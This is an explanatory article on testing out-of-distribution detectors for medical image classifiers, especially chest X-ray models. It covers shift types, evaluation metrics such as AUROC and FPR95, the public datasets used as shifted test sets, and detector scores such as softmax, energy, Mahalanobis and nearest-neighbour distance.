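# Testing out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging with images from other hospitals, machines and domains

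## What is an out-of-distribution test?

Out-of-distribution detection, a branch of machine learning, aims to recognise inputs that differ from a model's training data. In medical imaging, it is usually used to stop a diagnostic model from interpreting images it has no basis for interpreting, such as a knee radiograph sent by mistake to a lung-disease classifier. Researchers test a detector by mixing images like those the model was trained on with images from another hospital, machine or part of the body, or sometimes with everyday photographs, and counting how many of the unfamiliar images it detects. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set the pattern for such tests using handwritten digits and small photographs, and medical researchers later adapted it.

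### A classifier that always answers

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a number for each label on a fixed list. The running example here is a typical classifier of frontal chest radiographs, which Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) built in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. They took a network already trained to classify photographs and trained it further on part of Chest X-ray 14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs with labels for 14 findings. For each finding, the network computes a raw score z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts to a number between 0 and 1 that users read as a probability.

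This calculation still produces fourteen numbers when the image shows a knee instead of a chest. If one of them is high, the output attributes a lung disease to a knee. If all fourteen are low, the result is hardly better, because a healthy chest produces the same output in the original design. Wollek and colleagues therefore added a fifteenth output, "no finding", which should be high for a healthy chest, so that fifteen low numbers can mean "not a chest radiograph". But training on chests alone does not make the model give fifteen low numbers for a knee. A knee image can be filed as a chest through ordinary error, because staff label and archive images partly by hand and some patients have several body parts X-rayed.

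Other classifiers have to pick one label from the list. They normally use the softmax function, which computes e^z from each label's score z and divides it by the sum of these values over all labels. The outputs add up to 1 for any image, so with ten labels, at least one gets 10% or more even if none of them fits.

The answer can also come with high confidence. The exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between the raw scores. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the leading label a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

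Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by larger and larger factors drives the softmax confidence towards 100%, under a mild condition on the network's weights. ReLUs are common units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero (or, in the "leaky" variant, shrink it). A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region the raw scores are straight-line functions of the input. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the leading score and the rest keeps growing. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. It still shows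 that the design of these networks does not guarantee low confidence on strange inputs. An older design, the radial basis function network, does, because its outputs flatten towards an even split as the input moves away from the training data.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and two kinds of shift

A classifier's measured accuracy is based on the assumption that future images come from the same distribution as the training images. This distribution is the joint probability p(x, y) of image x occurring with correct label y. It is the product of p(x), how often images of a given appearance occur, and p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. In-distribution (ID) images come from the training distribution. In the running example, these are frontal chest radiographs from the same collection as the training images, showing either findings on the list or no findings.

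Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a poor-contrast chest radiograph from a patient with lung opacity, given to a model trained only on images with normal contrast. The image looks different, but "lung opacity" is still one of the model's labels and the correct one, and the model may well classify it correctly.

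Semantic shift means that the image shows a class the model never learned. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) created this shift deliberately by training a classifier for frontal chest X-rays on 10 of the 14 findings in the same public collection. They held out the other four, including pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). An X-ray of a pneumothorax matches the training images in format, body part and view, but the classifier has no label for the disease.

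Papers agree more on how to describe this second kind of shift in words than on how to write it in notation. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines semantic shift as a change in p(y), the frequency of the labels, which also changes p(x) because new kinds of object look new. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays roughly the same. The first definition suits a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The second seems to fit the pneumothorax better, because the correct answer changes while the image as a whole barely does. A knee changes both the image and the correct answer. Hong and colleagues put wrong body parts and wrong types of scan in a separate category, "contextual shift", but under the broader definition a knee is a case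 of semantic shift, since none of the learned labels applies to it.

There is no natural threshold for how far an image must depart from the training data to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Anthony and colleagues define OOD separately for each experiment, arguing that an absolute boundary fixed in advance would presuppose a perfect detector. In practice, an image is OOD because the people running the test have decided that a detector should catch it. They may choose images that closely resemble the training data (near-OOD) or ones that plainly differ from it (far-OOD).

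### Running the test

An OOD detector gives each image x a score s(x) and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more unusual image. The score may come, for instance, from the classifier's confidence or from the image's distance to the training images in the network's feature space. For the chest classifier, a test goes as follows.

1. Train the classifier on one part of a single source. Wollek and colleagues used 78,468 radiographs.
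2. Hold back other images from that source as ID examples, making sure that no patient appears in both parts. They kept 11,219 for validation, meaning adjustments along the way, and 22,433 for the final test.
3. Add images from elsewhere and declare them OOD. One of their outside sets held 3,860 hand radiographs of children.
4. Compute the detector's score for every ID and every OOD test image, without telling the detector which is which.
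5. Choose a threshold, using validation images.
6. Count the errors, which are of two kinds: ID images that the detector flags (false alarms) and OOD images that it accepts (misses).

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. Developers might, for example, adjust the threshold until it separates chest radiographs from one batch of handwritten digits, then test it on a second batch of handwritten digits. This assumes that OOD images are all alike, which Cao and colleagues call a common and overly optimistic assumption. They divided their unrelated images (photographs, symbols, limb radiographs and so on) into 14 groups, used three chosen at random to set up the detector and tested it on the other 11. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, similarly recommend that researchers set the threshold on ID images,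 or on a separate OOD set not used in the final test, and then keep it for every OOD set, since a working system has only one threshold.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers summarise the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID image. For example, suppose three ID radiographs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD image at 0.4 scores higher than two of the ID images, and the OOD images at 0.7 and 0.9 each score higher than all three. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one OOD and one ID image, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.) A detector that scored images at random would get about 0.5, and one that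 scored every OOD image above every ID image would get 1.

The name comes from a graph that plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images flagged as the threshold moves down from the top of the scale. In the example, the curve rises to two thirds of the OOD images before any ID image is flagged, and reaches all of them only after one of the three ID images has been flagged. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1, which is 8/9 again.

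AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even when individual scores mean little. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking images by confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show how far apart they are, which matters to whoever sets the threshold. If the ID scores were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13 and the OOD scores 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15, the order would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 8/9. But all the scores would lie within 0.05 of each other, so a tiny change in the threshold could turn a cautious detector into a useless one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrated this by simulating detectors with near-identical AUROCs and very different spreads of scores. Even a perfect AUROC of 1.0 guarantees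 only that some error-free threshold exists for those test images.

FPR95 fixes a threshold and counts. Take 1,000 ID radiographs and 1,000 OOD images. Line up the ID scores and put the threshold where the detector accepts 950 of the ID radiographs and flags the 50 most unusual. Those 50 false alarms are the agreed price. Now look at the OOD images. If 200 of them score below the threshold, the detector accepts 200 out of 1,000 and its FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better, and 0% would mean that no OOD image reached the classifier. (Equal numbers of each kind are a convenience of the test; in a hospital OOD images are probably far rarer, which changes what a flag is worth.)

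The letters stand for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where "positive" means ID. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) uses this definition, counting an accepted ID image as a true positive and an accepted OOD image as a false positive. A reader used to medical tests, in which a positive is the thing one is looking for, would expect the reverse, and some papers define it that way. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD images as the positive class, as does the work it compares itself against. Its false positive rate is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. For the imaginary detector above, a threshold that catches 950 of the 1,000 OOD images might also flag 400 of the 1,000 ID radiographs. The second definition would then give a rate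 of 40%, compared with 20% under the first, for the same detector and images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers treat ID images as the positive class and others treat OOD images as positive, so figures reported under the same name were different measures. They also found papers that never stated which class was positive. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

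### What the chosen images stand in for

The held-back radiographs in the test set are a sample of the population the classifier was trained on, so error rates on them apply, within sampling error, to future radiographs from that population. No comparable population exists for the OOD images. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything else that might reach a chest classifier, so researchers choose a few sets of images and assume that these represent the inputs nobody has listed.

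The choice of OOD set can change which of two detectors ranks higher. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two published detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on a classifier of small photographs, setting each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. ODIN wrongly accepted 4% of the images in a set of assorted small photographs, 11% in a set of scenes and 51% in a set of house numbers. SNGP wrongly accepted 14%, 5% and 5%. The house numbers were therefore by far the hardest set for ODIN but tied for the easiest for SNGP.

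Theory does not remove the need for the assumption. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) observes that, without assumptions about the OOD inputs, a network's outputs on them can be arbitrarily bad. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn to detect many kinds of OOD data unless the distributions involved meet certain conditions. A hospital cannot check such conditions for images it has not yet received. Cao and colleagues took more care than most to test on groups of images that were new to their detectors, but they still expected images arriving after deployment to vary in ways that the developers' selection had not covered.

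## Which images are used as the shifted test set, and why?

Researchers mostly take out-of-distribution test images from public datasets that other people collected for other purposes. For a classifier of adult frontal chest radiographs, these range from another hospital's chest films, which a layperson could hardly tell from the training images, to photographs of dogs and lorries. The test images vary in how they differ from the training images and in how likely a hospital is to encounter them.

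### From another hospital to a photograph

An X-ray from another hospital shows the same body part from the same direction, and the classifier's list of findings still applies, but the patients, equipment, exposure settings and image processing may all be different. Researchers test on such images because hospitals often install software that a developer trained elsewhere. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) set up a detector on American chest X-rays and tested it on Spanish ones. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) also moved a model between hospitals and called the new images out-of-distribution, but they measured whether its diagnoses stayed correct rather than whether the new images could be detected.

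A new machine in the same hospital is in principle a smaller change than a new hospital. When a hospital replaces an X-ray unit, the patients and staff stay the same, but contrast, noise and sharpness may shift. The Spanish collection PadChest would allow a fairly clean test of this change, since it records each machine's manufacturer and whether the image came from computed radiography (a plate that a separate reader scans) or digital radiography (a detector that produces the image directly). But tests often combine a change of machine with a change of hospital. For example, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) puts films from "other hospitals or machines" into a single group.

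Another population means patients of a different age, sex or background. Children's images are the usual choice, because a child's film might be sent to software built for adults. Children have the same organs as adults but in different proportions, and staff take their images differently. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, point out that radiographers often X-ray children from front to back, with the heart further from the detector, so that it casts a larger shadow. A model trained on adult films taken from back to front could mistake that shadow for an enlarged heart. However, the 5,856 children's films that Zamzmi and colleagues used come, by their account, from patients ranging from infants to 18-year-olds, and the oldest look much like adults. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) tests sex instead. Its models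 were trained to detect fluid around the lungs on men's films only, and the OOD images were women's films from the same collection, so the hospital stayed the same, unlike in most population tests.

A lateral chest X-ray is taken from the side, so the lungs overlap and the heart has a different outline than in a frontal image, though the patient and disease can be the same. Lateral images are probably the most common type to get mixed in with frontal ones by mistake, because a standard examination often includes both views. PadChest contains 51,124 lateral images and 96,010 standard frontal ones. Software could in theory sort them using the information stored with each file, but that information did not include the view for 20,367 PadChest images, so Bustos and colleagues had to use a neural network to identify it. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution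 Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, built a detector specifically for this error.

Limb X-rays share the physics, greyscale and bright bones of chest X-rays, but none of the chest labels apply to them. They represent mistakes such as a knee X-ray misfiled as a chest X-ray. Wollek and colleagues warn that where software sets the order in which a radiologist reads films, a knee with a high score for lung disease could move up the queue and make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer. The opposite error, in which the classifier reports nothing wrong, is harder to notice. In an example from *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, a chest classifier given a foot X-ray returned "No finding".

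PadChest gives a rough idea of how often images of other body parts end up in a chest X-ray dataset. Its makers started with 168,171 images and removed 23, about one in 7,300, because the recorded protocol was for a different area, such as the upper arm or the abdomen. This count includes only images whose protocol was recorded correctly, so it would leave out a knee X-ray recorded as a chest X-ray.

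A mammogram is also a greyscale X-ray image, but it shows a breast rather than the lungs, heart and ribcage. Its small details can still resemble those of a chest film. *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection* describes software trained only on mammograms to add and remove lesions. When applied to patches of chest film, it slightly improved a network's recognition of lung nodules (the AUC, here the AUROC for nodules, rose from 0.964 to about 0.975). A mammogram therefore helps test whether a detector responds to the anatomy or only to the general look of an X-ray. It also represents a misrouted image, though a less likely one than a limb film, since mammography normally has its own machines. Breast software can likewise receive the wrong kind of image, and *Analysis of Invasive Breast Cancer in Mammograms Using YOLO* (2025) puts a filter in front of its cancer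 detector to reject anything that does not look like a mammogram.

A computed tomography (CT) slice can show the same chest and the same disease as a chest radiograph, but it is a different type of image. Both are made with X-rays, but a radiograph is a shadow of everything between the X-ray tube and the detector, whereas a CT slice is a cross-section of the body reconstructed by a computer. Testing with CT slices represents the case of an archive supplying the wrong type of scan. This mistake does seem to occur, since PadChest excludes 871 images whose records listed the scan type as CT or did not list it, though the count does not separate the two causes.

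Photographs have almost nothing in common with chest X-rays except that both are grids of pixels. Wollek and colleagues say that photographs are not part of a radiology department's image processing and can be assumed not to turn up there. Hong and colleagues mention deliberate attack as one way that plainly wrong inputs, including non-medical images, could reach a medical model. Apart from that risk, photographs are used in these tests because they are plentiful and because the field began with them. In the running example, they come from ImageNet, which was also used to pretrain the network, so they are new only as inputs to the chest task.

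### The public datasets

Four large collections supply most of the chest films mentioned here.

| Collection | Origin | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Maryland, US | 112,120 frontal films, 30,805 patients | 14 findings, which software extracted from radiologists' reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, US | 224,316 films, 65,240 patients | 14 categories, also extracted from reports |
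| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, US | 215,695 examinations of one or more images, as Azizi and colleagues count them | Azizi and colleagues used the images without labels |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 images, 67,625 patients | 174 findings and 19 diagnoses; physicians labelled 27% of the reports and a neural network the rest |

Each of the four datasets comes from a single institution, and three are American. "Another hospital" in a published test therefore often means one hospital in Alicante or Maryland, with its own machines and practices.

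For other body parts, Wollek and colleagues used MURA (40,561 radiographs of the upper limb, labelled normal or abnormal), Bone Age (12,811 hand radiographs of children, labelled with age) and IRMA (14,410 radiographs of many body parts). For photographs, they used ImageNet, which has more than a million images from the web, labelled with the objects in them. Azizi and colleagues used mammograms from 89,018 cases in the UK and 41,043 at a Chicago hospital. Each case has two views of each breast and a label for whether a biopsy confirmed cancer within 39 months of screening.

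### Why the source serves as the label

An OOD test uses almost none of these labels. Testing a pneumonia classifier requires someone to identify which films show pneumonia, but all 40,561 images in MURA can be labelled OOD for a chest classifier without anyone looking at them, because they all show limbs. Public datasets also let other groups repeat the experiment, which is the reason Wollek and colleagues give for choosing them.

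Rare clinical inputs are far harder to collect. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports a search for badly prepared films in a pool of 64,373 chest radiographs. The researchers picked out the films by hand and wanted up to 250 of each of six kinds, including films with inverted greys and films missing at least half of one lung. They reached 250 for four kinds, but ended up with only 23 films where the head was not at the top and 13 with no anatomy. With 13 images, a single miss changes the detection rate by almost eight percentage points.

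Existing labels and datasets limit which shifted images can be tested. CheXpert labels X-rays that show "support devices", which include pacemakers and other equipment. The Mahalanobis study needed pacemakers alone, as a distinct and realistic feature that a model trained on device-free X-rays would not have seen. The label was not good enough for this, so the researchers separated the pacemaker images in an extra step. *DIsoN* (2025) reuses that setup, with 23,345 device-free X-rays as the ID images. For its skin and breast-ultrasound tests, it uses images that people had checked individually for rulers and written annotations. PadChest has only 274 images taken under its protocol for small children. Cao and colleagues found no suitable images of unseen diseases for a tissue-slide classifier, so they left that test out.

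Images from a different dataset can be wrongly labelled OOD, because two datasets can share a source. *How Low Can You Go?* (2023) notes that the RSNA Pneumonia Detection dataset, which 18 radiologists labelled by hand, is a subset of 30,000 films from the NIH collection. If it were used as "another hospital" for a model trained on NIH's ChestX-ray14, the detector would have to reject images from the model's own training distribution, and possibly its training images. *CLASP* (2026) uses RSNA films as ID and NIH films with other findings as OOD, but removes the duplicates first. IRMA poses a similar problem because it contains chest films among its other radiographs. Wollek and colleagues removed them using the dataset's anatomical codes, which left 7,720 images.

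A harder problem is that images labelled OOD by their source can differ from the ID images in many ways at once. In Cao and colleagues' first experiment, the ID images are frontal films from the NIH, while the OOD lateral, front-to-back and children's films all come from PadChest, so the hospital and country change along with the view or age. A detector that responded only to some trait of Spanish films would score well on lateral views without having learned anything about views. Cao and colleagues' second experiment avoids this by training on PadChest's lateral films and using its frontal ones as OOD. Zamzmi and colleagues' detector flagged the change when tested on children's films, but they warn that this doesn't show it had noticed the patients' age, because the site or the imaging technique could equally have triggered it.

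### Three ways to classify the same images

Cao and colleagues sort OOD images into three "use-cases" by the kind of mistake behind them. The first is an input unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray or a photograph. The second is an input that was prepared incorrectly because it is blurred, low in contrast, taken from the wrong side or saved in the wrong format. The third is a relevant, correctly prepared input that is unfamiliar only because selection bias kept similar images out of the training data. Their main example of this is an unseen disease, which was the case their detectors could not handle.

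Hong and colleagues instead classify shifts by which of seven image properties has changed. A change in the disease or other target is semantic shift. Four other properties are covariates: view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group. They argue that covariates should vary within the training data anyway, since a robust model has to handle that variation. A change in the type of scan or the body part is contextual shift, a separate category because these two properties determine whether the model's answer can be meaningful.

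The near/far scheme, which sorts images only by their resemblance to the training data, comes from research on everyday photographs, and *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) adapts a benchmark of that kind for medicine. Yang and colleagues add a group for covariate-shifted ID images, which look different from the training images but belong to known classes, and which the detector should accept. Their example test uses a classifier trained on 4,944 chest X-rays from the region of Valencia to detect COVID-19. The covariate-shifted ID group contained 375 other chest X-rays, from a German hospital and a further collection. The near-OOD group combined 200 hand X-rays with 544 COVID CT images, and the far-OOD group consisted of handwritten digits, textures and small photographs.

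The table compares the three schemes. An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a paper's definitions but is not stated in the paper.

| Image given to an adult frontal chest classifier | Cao and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult frontal film, another hospital | Badly prepared* | Covariate | Covariate-shifted ID |
| Child's frontal film | Badly prepared | Covariate | Covariate-shifted ID* |
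| Lateral film | Badly prepared | Covariate | Covariate-shifted ID* |
| Frontal film, unseen disease | Selection bias | Semantic | Near-OOD* |
| Limb X-ray | Unrelated | Contextual* | Near-OOD |
| Mammogram | Unrelated* | Contextual* | Near-OOD* |
| CT slice, known disease | Unrelated* | Contextual | Near-OOD |
| Photograph | Unrelated | Contextual | Far-OOD |

The child's film fits awkwardly in the first column because nobody prepared it badly, and if the training set lacked children, selection bias would seem the better description. The film counts as covariate shift under both of the other columns, but they may still differ on what the detector should do with it. Hong and colleagues want a detector to flag covariate shift when the image is far enough from the training data, and *CLASP* likewise uses children's films as "covariate OOD" for its detector to catch. Under Yang and colleagues'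 definition, the detector should let such a film through, provided its diagnosis is on the list.

Papers also define "near" and "far" differently. *COOkeD* (2025) calls images near-OOD when only their semantic content shifts, and far-OOD when their appearance also changes substantially. In *OpenMIBOOD*'s tests on tissue slides, even the far-OOD images are microscope slides, with a different stain and medical purpose, whereas Yang and colleagues use non-medical images as far-OOD. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the usual split is based on how hard the images are to detect rather than on resemblance, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), because ImageNet's classes are too varied for a strict ranking by meaning. Under that split, near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD ones almost by definition.

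The definitions can differ widely, as the CT slice shows. Suppose it comes from a patient with lung opacity, a hazy area that the chest classifier has learned to recognise on ordinary films. The slice then contains no new class, so Hong and colleagues argue that the general framework built on semantic and covariate shift would treat it as a case of covariate shift, like a chest film with poor contrast. *COOkeD* explicitly counts an input without semantic shift as ID, since the classifier should be able to handle it. If this rule is taken literally, a detector should accept the CT slice.

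Yang and colleagues describe their OOD images as coming from completely different classes, but their near-OOD group includes COVID CT images, at least some of which presumably show the disease their classifier is meant to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) treats a change in the type of scan as far-OOD and reserves near-OOD for classes held out of the same dataset, whereas *MARVEL* (2026) treats such a change as near-OOD and reserves far-OOD for everyday photographs. The same slice could therefore be ID, near-OOD or far-OOD, depending on the definitions used.

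For a hospital, Hong and colleagues' answer seems the easiest to defend. They would reject the CT slice because a classifier trained only on projections has no basis for interpreting a cross-section, whatever the disease. The drawback is that their category groups the CT slice, the knee image and the holiday snapshot together, although the first two can plausibly reach a chest classifier and the third hardly can. A score for "contextual shift" or "near-OOD" therefore means little unless the reader knows which datasets it covers.

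## How does a detector score an image?

A detector reduces every image to a single number, called a score. The score can come from the classifier's outputs, from its intermediate features, or from a separate model that reconstructs the image. Each approach relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar images behave, and that assumption determines which shifts it can detect. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual image, although many papers use the opposite sign.

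### The classifier's own output

The oldest score uses the softmax output. If p_c is the softmax value for label c, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) score is

s(x) = −max_c p_c

Hendrycks and Gimpel used this score for their handwritten digits. It relies on the classifier concentrating its output on one label for familiar images and dividing it among several for unfamiliar ones. The score should therefore rise for an image that falls between the known classes, such as one of an unseen disease that looks a little like two known ones.

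Softmax discards some information, because adding the same amount to every raw score leaves its output unchanged. Suppose three labels get raw scores of 8, 6 and 1 for one image and 2, 0 and −5 for another. The leading label gets 88% both times, even though the first image produced a much stronger response. The maximum logit score keeps this difference ("logit" is another name for the raw score z):

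s(x) = −max_c z_c

It gives −8 for the first image and −2 for the second. The energy score uses all the raw scores:

s(x) = −log Σ_c e^(z_c)

This gives −8.13 and −2.13. Energy and maximum logit both rely on familiar images producing larger raw scores, so they should rise for an image, such as one of a limb, that lacks the patterns the classifier responds to. The two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of labels, which is 1.1 for three labels, so they often rank images almost identically. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own detector with 40 others on microscope slides of tumours. With one set of features per slide, the AUROCs of energy and maximum logit agreed to within 0.003 on all six OOD sets with detailed results.

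The assumption behind these scores can fail badly. *OpenMIBOOD* includes a classifier trained to recognise surgical instruments in video frames from gallbladder operations. One of the benchmark's OOD sets shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. When the classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on the pig frames. The robotic instruments lay mostly near the graspers in the feature space, and the classifier seems to have used that label for instruments that fitted no other. The output-based methods had an average AUROC of 0.34 on this set, well below chance, so they tended to rate the pig frames as more normal than the familiar ones.

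### Chest films with several findings

Softmax suits a classifier that has to pick one label, but a chest film can show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. If both findings get a raw score of 5 and the rest get very low ones, softmax gives each about 50%. The MSP score would then be low enough to make a film with two obvious findings look doubtful. The running example uses sigmoid outputs, which are calculated separately for each finding, so both get 99%.

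For this kind of model, Wollek and colleagues tested the maximum logit and a form of energy that treats each label separately. The term for label c is log(1 + e^(z_c)), which is near zero when the raw score z_c is very negative and close to z_c when it is large. Since this term always rises with z_c, scoring images by their largest term should rank them in the same order as the maximum logit. A film would score higher for having several findings only if the terms were added together.

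Both scores depend on the fifteenth output, "no finding", because without it a detector would flag images of healthy chests as well as the knee image. Wollek and colleagues' own method, in-distribution voting, sets a separate threshold for each label and accepts an image if at least one label passes its threshold.

### Distance in feature space

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a stack of small maps, each showing where in the image a pattern occurs. Averaging the values in each map gives one number per pattern, and the list of these numbers is the image's feature vector, f. A distance-based detector measures how far f is from the feature vectors of the training images.

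For the Mahalanobis distance, the detector's developers first compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training vectors in each class. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance to the class is

D(f) = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

and the score is the smallest such distance over all the classes. The assumption is that each class forms a single cloud in feature space, shaped roughly like a normal distribution, and that OOD images fall outside every cloud.

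Two features are enough to show how this works. Suppose the mean is (0,0), the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The points (2,0) and (0,2) both lie 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance is now √(f₁²/4 + f₂²/0.25), which comes to 1 for the first point and 4 for the second. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. To score 4 along the first axis, an image would have to lie as far out as (8,0). (Some papers leave out the square root and would report 1 and 16, which ranks the points in the same order.)

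A difference from the training images therefore adds little to the Mahalanobis distance if it lies in a direction where those images already vary a lot. If the first feature tracks exposure, and the training films come from machines with very different exposure settings, a badly exposed film may score as ordinary. A knee should still stand out if it differs in features that hardly vary between chests. An unseen disease is harder to detect if it changes the same features that already differ between sick and healthy patients. That would fit the pattern Hong and colleagues describe, in which Mahalanobis methods tend to detect wrong body parts and types of scan well but unseen diseases poorly.

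The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate when there are many features. The last stage of ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them, so the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes this high dimensionality as a weakness of the method, particularly for telling apart diseases in the same part of the body.

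A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need a mean or a covariance matrix. Its score is the distance from f to the k-th closest training vector:

s(x) = ‖f − f_(k)‖

The nearest-neighbour score assumes only that a familiar image has similar training images close by. Suppose the training images of one class form two clumps around (−3,0) and (3,0), perhaps because they come from two machines. Their mean is (0,0), where there are no training images. An image at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, but its nearest neighbour is about 3 units away. The nearest-neighbour score should therefore be higher for images that fall between groups of training images. However, ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so a feature with a lot of irrelevant variation can outweigh an informative one. When Kahya and colleagues compared the two scores on slides of pancreatic cancer,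 with lung cancer as in-distribution, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.91 and nearest neighbours 0.81.

### Residuals and reconstruction

The Residual score ignores the directions in which the training images vary most. It keeps only the part of the feature vector that lies along the low-variance directions, f_low, and measures its length:

s(x) = ‖f_low‖

In the two-feature example, only the second direction remains, so (2,0) scores 0 and (0,2) scores 2. The method assumes that familiar images lie close to a flat surface in feature space. It should detect images that lie off this surface because they combine features in ways that chest films do not, even if each feature is ordinary on its own.

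ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines this residual with the classifier's output. It rescales the residual to the size of a raw score and treats it as the score of an extra label, in effect "none of the above". Apart from a transformation that does not affect the ranking, the result is

s(x) = α‖f_low‖ − log Σ_c e^(z_c)

where α is a constant fixed on the training images. The first term rises when the features are strange and the second when the raw scores are weak, so ViM should catch some shifts that either term alone would miss. But a misleading energy term can also spoil a useful residual. One *OpenMIBOOD* test used surgical frames with moderate smoke, which comes from burning tissue during an operation. Energy had an AUROC of 0.24 on these frames, and ViM did noticeably worse than Residual alone.

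Reconstruction methods use a separate network that compresses an image x into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it as x̂. Developers train it on ID images only and use the average squared error over the n pixels as the score:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

Reconstruction methods assume that the network will rebuild unfamiliar content badly. The Residual score is a simple, related method because it compresses by discarding the low-variance directions, and the residual is what is lost.

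Because the rebuilding network does not depend on the classifier, its error can reveal a missing lung or an unfamiliar object unrelated to the classifier's labels. The score can miss small changes because it averages the error over the whole image. If an unfamiliar lesion covers 1% of the pixels and their error is ten times the normal level, the score rises by only 9%. An almost blank image may be easier to rebuild than a normal chest film, which would give it a lower score.

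### Why the layer matters

The features also depend on the layer they come from. Early layers carry contrast, edges and texture. Later layers combine these into whatever the task needs and lose much of the rest. The smoke frames in *OpenMIBOOD* illustrate the loss. The smoke often appeared in parts of the frame without instruments, and a classifier of instruments has little reason to represent those parts in its later layers. The benchmark's researchers expect that smoke would have a stronger effect on a classifier of organs, since it can hide them. (The Invisible Gorilla study takes its name from a similar kind of blind spot.)

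In a test on chest films, the middle layer worked best. Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *FRODO*, trained a network to detect emphysema, a lung disease, on films from ChestX-ray14 and measured the Mahalanobis distance at five of its layers. They used 21,176 other films from that collection as ID images. The 14,821 OOD images came from their own hospital and included lateral films, heads, limbs, abdomens, and frontal films that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. The third layer gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for MSP. Lateral films were the hardest to detect, though the detector caught 90% of them. Çallı and colleagues acknowledge that the ID and OOD images came from different sources, so the distance may partly have measured the difference between hospitals.

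The best layer also depends on the type of shift. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* added grey squares or white rings to held-out chest X-rays and measured the distance after every operation in the network. Squares were easier to detect in earlier layers, while rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Combining the layers with weights tuned for one shape worsened detection of the other.

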